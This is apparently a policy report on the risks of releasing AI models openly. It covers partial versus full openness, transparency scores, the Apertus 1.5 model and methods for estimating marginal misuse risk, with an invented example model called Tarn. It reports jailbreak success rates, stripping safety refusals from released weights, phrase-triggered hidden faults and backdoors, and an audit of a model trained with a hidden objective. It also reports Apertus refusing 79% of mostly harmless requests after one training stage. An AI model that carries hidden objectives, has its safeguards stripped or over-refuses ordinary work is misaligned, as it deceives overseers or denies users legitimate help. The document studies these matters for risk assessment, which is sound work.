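Hidden faults provide the best argument that partial openness has a risk of its own. Suppose a hospital notices that its model gives strange answers whenever a certain phrase appears. The provider of a closed model can search the training data for the phrase, retrain the model and replace it for everyone. If the model is fully open, the hospital can search the data itself, or ask a university to do so, and warn other adopters.

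If the model is open-weight and the data are private, the hospital can reproduce the fault but has to ask the developer to look for the cause. The developer may have no duty to help and may not want to reveal what is in its data. Any correction would also have to reach every copy of the model.

The disadvantage is smaller when someone can repair a model without knowing what caused the fault. Hirundo, for example, changed Qwen3-Coder without needing Alibaba's training data. A closed model is better only if its provider investigates, because nobody else can examine the model or the data.

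Full openness helps adopters patch a model mainly when they don't have to retrain it from scratch. Xu and colleagues estimate that the main training runs for Apertus 1.5 took roughly 2 million processor-hours, on top of the original training of Apertus 1.0. Few adopters could repeat that. But the team also published copies of the model from several stages of training, so an adopter who dislikes the result of a late stage can continue training from an earlier copy.

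Modification also complicates accountability, and Casper and colleagues note that it often spans several countries. Publishing the training data helps investigators check what the original developer did, but not what a later modifier did. A fully open model may also come from a university with little money to compensate anyone harmed.

### Does publishing weights go with openness about everything else?

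Companies that publish weights do not always disclose more about the rest of their work. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, such as where their data came from, how they tested their models and how people use them. The average score was about 41.

Developers of open models scored higher on average, but they fell into two groups. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, averaged 30. The published averages imply a score of about 40 for Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose flagship models were closed, so these four large companies disclosed more on average than DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba.

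The index measures what companies disclose, so it leaves out the tests that outsiders can run on public weights. The scores also partly reflect the effort companies put into reporting, since those that prepared their own reports for the index did considerably better. The researchers had to collect the information on Alibaba and DeepSeek themselves.

Even so, a company that releases its model's weights is not necessarily transparent about other things. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. No company, open or closed, adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model.

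### What can outsiders check in Apertus?

Apertus 1.5 is a useful test of full openness because its developers published so much and described their mistakes in detail.

Outsiders can find out which stage of training produced some of the model's behaviour. Xu and colleagues tested the smaller version on a set of mostly harmless requests that look harmful. It refused 7.6% of them before it was trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and 79% afterwards. Some refusals were reasonable, so the figures do not measure excessive caution exactly, but the increase clearly happened at that stage. With a typical open-weight release, outsiders would see only the finished model and would have to guess which stage made it cautious.

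Published data also allow some studies that would otherwise be very difficult. Ai2 reports that Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's training data and intermediate checkpoints to show that paraphrased test questions can inflate a model's apparent progress. Another group searched the data to study how models reason about drug names. Ai2 has an interest in promoting its own models, but researchers need the data to answer questions like these.

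*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) recommends that researchers use models with published data, code and checkpoints where possible. It adds that such models give researchers only an opportunity to interpret results properly. Researchers can still choose a bad test or draw the wrong conclusion from a good one.

Full openness did little to protect Apertus against misuse. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that people can remove its refusals, and say its main defence is its limited ability rather than its safety training. The smaller version complied with 1.3% of direct harmful requests, but with 31.5% of those that used human-written jailbreaks.

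The team therefore also made and tested versions without refusals. These versions produced realistic-looking instructions for weapons, but the team found that the instructions added nothing to what is already on the web and were not enough for someone to build a weapon at home. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a security company, found Apertus much less useful for hacking than other common open-weight models. These results are reassuring about Apertus, but they would not apply to a more capable model released just as openly.

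Some of Apertus 1.5's behaviour remains unexplained even though its training data is public. The model sometimes says that another company made it, especially in less widely used languages, which Apertus 1.0 did not do. The team searched the data from the later stages of training and found no examples that taught it to say this. They suspect that it learned the habit indirectly from text written by other models. Outsiders can repeat the search instead of having to trust the team, but they may not find the cause either.

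### Who can read trillions of words?

The training data are also far too large for a person to read. The smaller version of Apertus 1.5 processed about 2.4 trillion tokens of text, not counting images, sound or the text used for Apertus 1.0. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 60,000 years to read it all.

Even the developers missed large problems at first. Their first training run for the smaller model left out high-quality English web text and data on mathematics and programming. The files were scattered across personal folders, with no complete list, and the software found only some of them. The model became worse at handling text, and the team had to discard the run and start again.

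A smaller fault came from a public image dataset. Some of its captions contained leftover instructions to the program that had written them, and the partly trained model sometimes repeated these instructions. Automatic checks had missed the problem, but the team found it by looking at the model's output.

The team did little direct checking of other parts of the data. For images and sound, it largely relied on whatever filtering the datasets' publishers had done. Its own network filter blocked dangerous websites but did not fully scan for sexual or violent content. Some datasets did not record which web page an image came from, so the team could not tell whether the page's owner had asked AI developers not to use it.

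Stricter rules would have excluded much more data. If the team had kept only material from websites whose permissions it had on record, it would have discarded about 96% of one large collection of images and text. Instead, it removed material from sites known to have opted out, which was about 2% of the collection. Publishing the list of datasets lets critics see this choice and object to it.

Public data are most useful for checking a specific suspicion, because searching for one phrase, website or test question is practical even in an enormous collection. Confirming that such a collection contains nothing harmful is impractical, whoever has access to it.

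### What do competition and access add?

A fair comparison also has to include the benefits of open models. According to OECD's *AI openness*, more than half of commercially available foundation models in 2025 were open-weight. These models let small companies build products without training their own, and let hospitals and governments keep sensitive data on their own computers. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* cites research on one marketplace, where the shares of open and closed models changed with their relative prices and abilities. This suggests that customers treat them as substitutes, so open models probably put some pressure on closed providers' prices.

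Access matters most where computing power is scarce. Gomes cites a 2024 study by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, which found that only 39 countries had public cloud data centres of the kind it counted, and 30 of those offered the processors AI needs. Organisations elsewhere can download a small model that runs on ordinary servers. The alternative is often to send their data to a foreign provider.

Landay worries about how much power closed providers have over who can use AI and at what price. Customers also find it harder to leave as their history builds up on a provider's service. He cites the US order that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June as an example of how quickly people can lose access.

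Most of these benefits come from the weights. A clinic does not need the training data to keep its patients' records private, and a small company does not need it to offer a cheaper chatbot. Researchers and new developers gain the most from published data and code. A developer that publishes weights but hides the data therefore provides most of the economic benefit and creates most of the misuse risk. Hiding the data prevents a lot of scrutiny and usually improves safety only slightly.

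Choosing a fully open model can also mean accepting weaker performance. Xu and colleagues say these models are still less capable than open-weight ones, and their team used only publicly available data and excluded material with restrictive licences. On one test of answering questions about documents, the smaller Apertus 1.5 scored 84.8%, while an Alibaba model of the same size scored 95.7%. For a hospital that uses a model to read medical forms, those extra errors could matter more than being able to inspect the training data.

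The benefits and harms also affect different people. A clinic with no local data centre may gain a great deal from a model that also helps a fraudster in another country. Adding up the gains and losses does not show whether the release was fair to the fraudster's victims, who had no say in it.

### Which comparisons has nobody made?

No published experiment seems to have tested how many more faults auditors find in the same model when they can see its training data. The closest is a 2025 study by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. This is encouraging for openness, but it does not show how much the data helped and how much the weights did.

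A better test would start with a fully open model such as Olmo. Researchers could plant the same faults in several copies, then give some auditors only the weights and others both the weights and the data. If both groups had equal time and similar skills, the difference in how many faults they found would show how much withholding the data hinders auditors. The difference might vary a lot between kinds of fault, since the data would probably be more useful for finding a planted phrase than a vague tendency to write insecure code.

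A similar experiment could measure how much the original training code and data help attackers. Two groups would get the same weights and try to teach the model a harmless skill that it lacks, but only one group would also get the code and data. Without such a test, people who favour withholding the code and data and people who think only the weights matter are both relying largely on judgement.

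Records of real misuse cannot fill this gap because the models also differ in ability. If criminals use Kimi more than Apertus, it is probably because Kimi is better at what they want to do, and Apertus's published data may have nothing to do with it.

The claim that restrictions push people towards less supervised models also needs better evidence. After Civitai banned models of real people, reporters could count thousands of them that reappeared on Hugging Face, but they couldn't count the users who gave up. A study of a future ban would have to count both the users who moved and those who gave up, and check whether those who moved did more or less harm than before.

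No one knows what share of adopters install corrected weights, either. Hosting sites could compare downloads of old and new versions, but a survey of companies that run open-weight models would probably give a better answer. It could also reveal whether adopters of fully open models ever look at the training data.

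## How should the risks of a particular release be scoped?

To scope a release, a developer or regulator should estimate how much harm people could do with the released parts, subtract the harm they could do without them (the baseline), and decide before testing what result would stop publication. Several published methods cover parts of this work, but none covers all of it. The estimate of added harm can change a great deal with the choice of baseline.

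### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness by marginal risk. The fullest method for doing so comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, who adapted it from computer security. An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and works through six steps:

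1. Identify the threat: who would attempt the misuse, with what resources, and how.
2. Describe the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm happens without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, perhaps by using the same models.
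6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on two kinds of misuse. They found a considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but anyone could now use a model that someone else had fine-tuned on pictures of a particular woman. The models ran on ordinary phones and laptops, so nobody could realistically stop them from spreading, although websites could still remove the versions made for this purpose.

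For finding flaws in software, they judged the marginal risk to be low. Attackers already had automatic tools for this, defenders could use the same tools first, and the team knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open-weight model. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox show that this judgment is now out of date. But the team stated its assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, so readers can see which part of the analysis to redo.

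Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. Four, on phishing, hacking, disinformation and biological weapons, offered no evidence of marginal risk. The biology study showed that a model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but much of that information was already on the internet. They point out that an incomplete study may still be right about the danger, but it can't show that open-weight models increased it.

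Better evidence can change the assessment of a release's risks. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with only a search engine. The novices used closed models such as o3, so the trial measured the effect of AI in general rather than the effect of publishing weights.

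The method's inventors acknowledge that it does not weigh the risks of a release against the benefits, cannot find dangers that nobody has thought of, and cannot make developers and websites work together.

### Does risk rise steadily with access?

A quicker approach is to rate the risks of each level of access. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) does this in a matrix covering seven levels of access and six kinds of risk. Brammer produced it with a working group of experts for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank.

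| Risk | Closed | Paper only | Hosted, answers only | Hosted, with research access | Gated download | Ungated download | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers race and cut corners | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High | High |
| Malicious use | Low | Low | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high | Medium-high | High |
| Abilities the developer did not foresee | Low | Low-medium | Low | Low | Medium-high | Medium-high | High |
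| Users ignore the rules | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| AI acts without human oversight | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Bias | Medium-high | Low | High | Medium-high | Medium | Medium | Medium |

Five of the six risks are highest for fully open models. The exception is bias, which Brammer rates highest for hosted models that give only answers, because such models can have millions of users who cannot look inside them. More access helps outsiders find a bias, but the developer cannot make people replace the biased version.

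The matrix is a useful checklist, but its ratings are rough. Brammer acknowledges relying on the group's judgement where research was lacking, including for the whole row on human oversight. The ratings also leave out how capable the model is, so a fully open toy model would score "high" for malicious use.

A bigger problem for partly open systems is that the download levels do not specify which parts a developer releases. Brammer allows for downloads that leave out the training data or even the weights, and the risks of these downloads differ greatly. As evidence that full openness leads to misuse, she cites researchers who removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. But Meta had kept Llama 2's training data private, so the example shows the danger of public weights and gives no reason to rate a fully open model as riskier than an open-weight one.

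### Should governments monitor before they restrict?

In July 2024 the US telecommunications agency, NTIA, advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence on the risks of open-weight models and prepare to act if those risks grew, but not to restrict the models then available (*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, 2024). Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency as saying that even with perfect forecasts of what models could do, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult".

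This was reasonable advice for the models of 2024. Restrictions would have immediately burdened researchers and small companies, and there was little evidence of added danger. A government that waits can also restrict later models.

The advice is less suitable for a much more capable model, because officials can do little about a model if they discover a danger after it is published. NTIA conceded that it had little insight into future systems. Monitoring would be more useful if a government decided in advance which findings would lead it to act, and tested the next model before its developer published the weights.

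### Whose abilities should a test assume?

Any estimate of marginal risk depends on the attacker, because a model that adds little to a state laboratory's abilities may add a lot to a student's. Zhang examined the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found very uneven descriptions of attackers. Magic, a small American company, specified a talented computer science student with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others mentioned only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" people, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attackers at all. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly not published such descriptions.

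Zhang proposes describing an attacker by six attributes. Infrastructure has four tiers and the other attributes have five.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | A tier in between | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill with AI | Writes prompts in an existing app | Builds tools and workflows around a model | Achieves what experts thought impossible |
| Knowledge of the field | None that is relevant | Can plan an approach | Intuitive mastery |
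| Organisation | One person or a few | 12 to 30 people with defined roles | An institution of 100 or more |
| Infrastructure | What the public can get | Restricted equipment, for example at a university | Large facilities of its own |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under a day | A week to a month | Over six months |

How the attacker is described affects the design of a test. A test might allow five attempts at a task for an attacker with an afternoon, and a hundred for one with six months. Two companies that assume different attackers can therefore report different marginal risks for the same model, even if neither has made a mistake.

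The six attributes allow 12,500 combinations, so a developer has to choose a few. For an open-weight model, it should describe at least the group that alters the model and the people who use the altered copy. Tse and colleagues make a similar point with four broader types, from ordinary users to groups with resources like a developer's own. They argue that how these types interact matters more than any one of them.

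### How much testing is proportionate?

Thorough testing is expensive, and most models do not need it. Casper and colleagues note that the cost of fine-tuning makes it particularly hard to test altered versions of thousands of models. But developers of leading open-weight models have often tested too little. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the review's evaluation standards, and most met none.

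Under the European law principle of proportionality, a regulator should not demand more than its purpose requires. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) applies this principle to model testing. A test must be informative enough to be worth doing, and if two tests are equally effective, the regulator should choose the less burdensome one. Researchers would therefore need to publish how burdensome their tests are as well as what they found.

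Tse and colleagues propose basing the amount of testing on how a release compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit. One that equals them would get standard tests, and one well below them would need only a simplified evaluation.

This saves effort, but the comparison is risky when closed models improve quickly. A rule based only on the gap with closed models would apply less scrutiny to Kimi K3.1 Pro because OpenAI's newest models are better at hacking, even though Kimi matches Mythos 5, which the American government restricted in June. A developer should therefore also set a fixed level of ability that always requires full testing.

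### Four dimensions and three zones

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 for Concordia AI and Z.AI covers the whole process, from planning a model to monitoring it after release. To judge how dangerous a release would be, a developer considers four dimensions:

- Deployment environment is where and how people will run the model, including what oversight exists.
- Threat source is who or what could cause harm, from criminals to ordinary mistakes.
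- Enabling capability is what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model by fine-tuning it, rather than what the released version does.
- Societal resilience is how well a society can prevent the harm or recover from it, for example by screening orders for DNA.

A release becomes dangerous when the model's ability, its range of users and the range of settings it is used in together exceed what society can absorb. Publishing the weights widens the range of both users and settings, so Tse and colleagues would treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

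The developer then places the release in one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is acceptable even for altered copies, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures, such as a staged release or access for approved researchers. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release and evaluates it again.

The requirement to consider altered copies is the framework's best feature. The method for combining the four dimensions is much vaguer, since it relies on "holistic judgment" without weights or scores. Two careful teams could put the same model in different zones, and a team that wanted to publish could probably find a reason to choose the green zone. Z.AI has an obvious interest in rules that let it keep publishing models.

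Resilience is also hard to apply to a worldwide release. A rich country may update its hospitals' software within weeks while a poorer one takes years, but both receive the same weights. A developer that considers only its home country will underestimate the harm elsewhere.

### Could access depend on demonstrated safety?

Özcan and colleagues propose making models more open as their developers provide better evidence of safety. Most models could remain freely available. For a more dangerous model with clear scientific value, they would limit downloads to verified researchers, as the UK Biobank does with medical data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment without access to the weights.

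Toh and Jain suggest three tiers. Models for learning would be deliberately limited and freely downloadable. Models for research and business would come with more identity checks as their abilities increased. The most capable models would be available only to vetted organisations, with no public weights. An independent body would decide the tier by scoring a system on capability, autonomy, the field in which people use it, and its purpose and safety record. The highest score would decide:

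tier = highest of (capability, autonomy, field, purpose and safety)

This rule prevents a developer from using a harmless purpose to offset a dangerous ability. A system sold for teaching schoolchildren would still go in the top tier if it could also design pathogens.

Autonomy is harder to score for an open-weight model because it depends on the software around the model. Someone can connect a simple chatbot to a program like OpenClaw and let it act for hours without supervision. The score should reflect what the model could do with freely available agent software, regardless of what the developer includes in the release.

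Tiers also achieve little if only some developers use them. Özcan and colleagues point out that in 2025 Anthropic warned of a potentially high weapons risk from Claude Opus 4, while DeepSeek published an open-weight model that did better on general benchmarks. The two models may not have been equally dangerous, since those benchmarks did not measure weapons risk, but nobody applied the same weapons-risk test to both.

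### Where do baselines and worst-case tests go wrong?

A baseline can change without the new model becoming any safer, as happened during OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, when two strong Chinese models came out.

Small increases also add up. Suppose five developers in turn release models that each raise the risk of some harm by 10%:

1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 ≈ 1.61

The total risk has risen by 61%, but no developer had to report an increase of more than 10%. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review this cumulative effect. One way is to compare each new model with two baselines, the models available now and those available on a fixed earlier date. The fixed baseline shows the accumulated increase, but using it also attributes to the newest model some risk that earlier models created.

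Worst-case tests have a different weakness, because their results depend on who runs them. The gpt-oss study is a good model, but even OpenAI's team could find only the abilities it managed to bring out. Zhang quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Developers should report the testers' budget, time and tools, and leave a margin for attackers more capable than the testers.

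### A sequence for scoping a release

The useful parts of these methods fit together in eight steps:

1. List every component and mark it as released, withheld or undecided.
2. Name the likely harms and describe the people who would cause them, including whoever would alter the model.
3. Choose a current baseline and a fixed one, and set limits on the added harm.
4. Test altered versions of the model, and give the baseline models the same treatment.
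5. List what nobody outside the company can check, and what nobody can check at all.
6. Assign each remaining task to a particular company or person.
7. Choose a release channel, such as hosted access, a gated release or public weights.
8. Decide what would trigger a review.

The limits belong in step three because a developer who already knows the results can easily choose limits that the model will pass.

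Steps five and six draw on *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), which advises companies to track important risks even when they cannot yet measure them. It also recommends giving each task to whoever has the information and ability to do it, or could most easily acquire them, though legal duties may fall on someone else.

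### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to release Tarn, an invented model that is good at programming. All the figures in this example are illustrative.

The company plans to publish Tarn's weights, architecture, serving software and model card, but keep the training data private. It has not decided whether to publish a detailed recipe for the late stage of training that made Tarn good at finding software flaws.

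The harm in question is extortion. A professional team removes Tarn's refusals and uploads the result. Criminal groups of 4 to 12 people, each with less than $50,000 and about a month to spend, use this copy to break into medium-sized companies and demand money. The company calculates:

added expected harm = (attempts × success rate × severity, with the release) − (attempts × success rate × severity, without it)

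Assume that criminals make 10,000 attempts a year and that each success costs the victim $200,000. With the best open-weight model already available, 2% of attempts succeed. With Tarn, 2.5% would:

- With Tarn: 10,000 × 2.5% × $200,000 = $50 million a year
- Without Tarn: 10,000 × 2% × $200,000 = $40 million a year

The release would add $10 million a year. The increase is $30 million compared with the fixed baseline, which is the best open-weight model from a year earlier. With that model, 1% of attempts succeeded, at a cost of $20 million.

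Before testing, the company set limits of $15 million over the current baseline and $35 million over the fixed baseline. The table shows how the result depends on what the company releases and what others have already published.

| Case | Success rate without Tarn | Success rate with Tarn | Added harm over current baseline | Added harm over fixed baseline | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
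| Public weights | 2% | 2.5% | $10 million | $30 million | Yes |
| Public weights and recipe | 2% | 3% | $20 million | $40 million | No |
| Public weights, after a rival's release | 2.4% | 2.5% | $2 million | $30 million | Yes |
| Public weights and recipe, after a rival's release | 2.4% | 3% | $12 million | $40 million | No |
| Hosted access only | 2% | 2.1% | $2 million | $22 million | Yes |

Publishing the recipe doubles the added harm over the current baseline, because it lets attackers improve Tarn further. If a rival has just published a similar model, the increase over the current baseline from releasing both the weights and the recipe falls to $12 million, which seems acceptable. Measured against the fixed baseline, the increase is still $40 million, which is over the limit.

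The company could fairly object that other developers caused much of that $40 million. If it cancels the release, criminals will still have the rival's model. A limit on accumulated harm would therefore work better if a regulator or a group of developers applied it to everyone.

The last row also shows that publishing Tarn's weights, instead of only hosting the model, would add $8 million a year in risk. The company can compare this with the benefits of letting people run the model themselves.

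Other assumptions matter as much as the success rate. If Tarn is so easy to use that criminals make 12,000 attempts instead of 10,000, annual harm rises to $60 million, and the release adds $20 million even without the recipe. If defenders use Tarn to fix enough flaws to lower the success rate from 2.5% to 2.2%, the release adds only $4 million.

Publishing the training data would probably have little effect on extortion, but it could help adopters trace a hidden fault. Suppose 2,000 companies adopt Tarn and there is a 1% chance of a fault that would cost each of them $100,000. The expected cost is $2 million. If public data let people find the cause in time to avoid half the damage, publishing it would save an expected $1 million. In this example, the company should publish the data, if it lawfully can, and withhold the recipe.

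### How certain are the results?

The calculation makes the estimate look more precise than it is. If testers ran each model 200 times on a simulated network, a 2% success rate would be four successes and a 2.5% rate would be five. That difference could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, they would need to run each model about 14,000 times. GLM-5.2 cost $46 per attempt in the British government's tests, and at that price the runs would cost about $640,000 per model.

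A cheaper option is to measure how far each attempt gets, which gives some information even when the attack fails. The company could then report a range. If it thinks Tarn's true success rate is between 2.2% and 3.5%, it would estimate the added harm at between $4 million and $30 million a year. The $15 million limit falls inside that range, so the company does not yet know whether Tarn passes.

Rare disasters are much harder to estimate. Suppose there would be five serious attempts at a biological attack while Tarn was in use, that Tarn would raise the chance of success for each from 0.01% to 0.02%, and that a successful attack would do $1 trillion of damage:

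5 × 0.01% × $1 trillion = $500 million

This one unlikely event outweighs all the extortion in the example. The estimate would fall to $50 million if the true increase in the chance of success were ten times smaller, and rise to $5 billion if it were ten times larger. Testing cannot settle which figure is right. Even if an altered version of Tarn failed at a relevant task 300 times in a row, its real success rate could plausibly be as high as 1%.

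For dangers like this, a limit on the model's abilities is more practical than a limit on expected harm. The company could decide in advance not to publish Tarn's weights if a modified version gave novices substantially more help with practical laboratory tasks than existing tools did. Such a limit would still require judgement, but experts can test whether the model exceeds it without guessing how many people will attempt an attack.

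### Choosing a channel and planning a review

In the example, the company cannot yet show that Tarn is within its limits, so it should not publish the weights immediately. It could host the model for two months, give defenders early access, and pay outside testers to try to do better than its own team. If the highest credible estimate then falls below $15 million and Tarn also passes the biology test, the company could publish the weights without the recipe. Tse and colleagues would call this a yellow-zone release.

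Adopters still could not check the private training data for a planted backdoor or for dangerous biological information that the company failed to filter out, though an independent auditor could. Nobody could count the criminals who use Tarn in private, so the figure of 10,000 attempts would remain a guess.

The company knows most about Tarn, so it should test altered versions and warn adopters that people can remove Tarn's refusals. The hosting site can scan the uploaded files and respond to reports about dangerous copies. Each adopter has to test Tarn for its own purpose and limit what the model can access.

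Tse and colleagues recommend retesting a model after any important change to its training data, later training, architecture, available tools or form of release. The company should also retest after certain outside events, such as the discovery of a new way of altering models, a traced attack, or an independent test in which Tarn succeeds more than 3% of the time. A review could lead the company to warn adopters, keep the recipe private for longer, or offer Tarn's successor only through hosted access.
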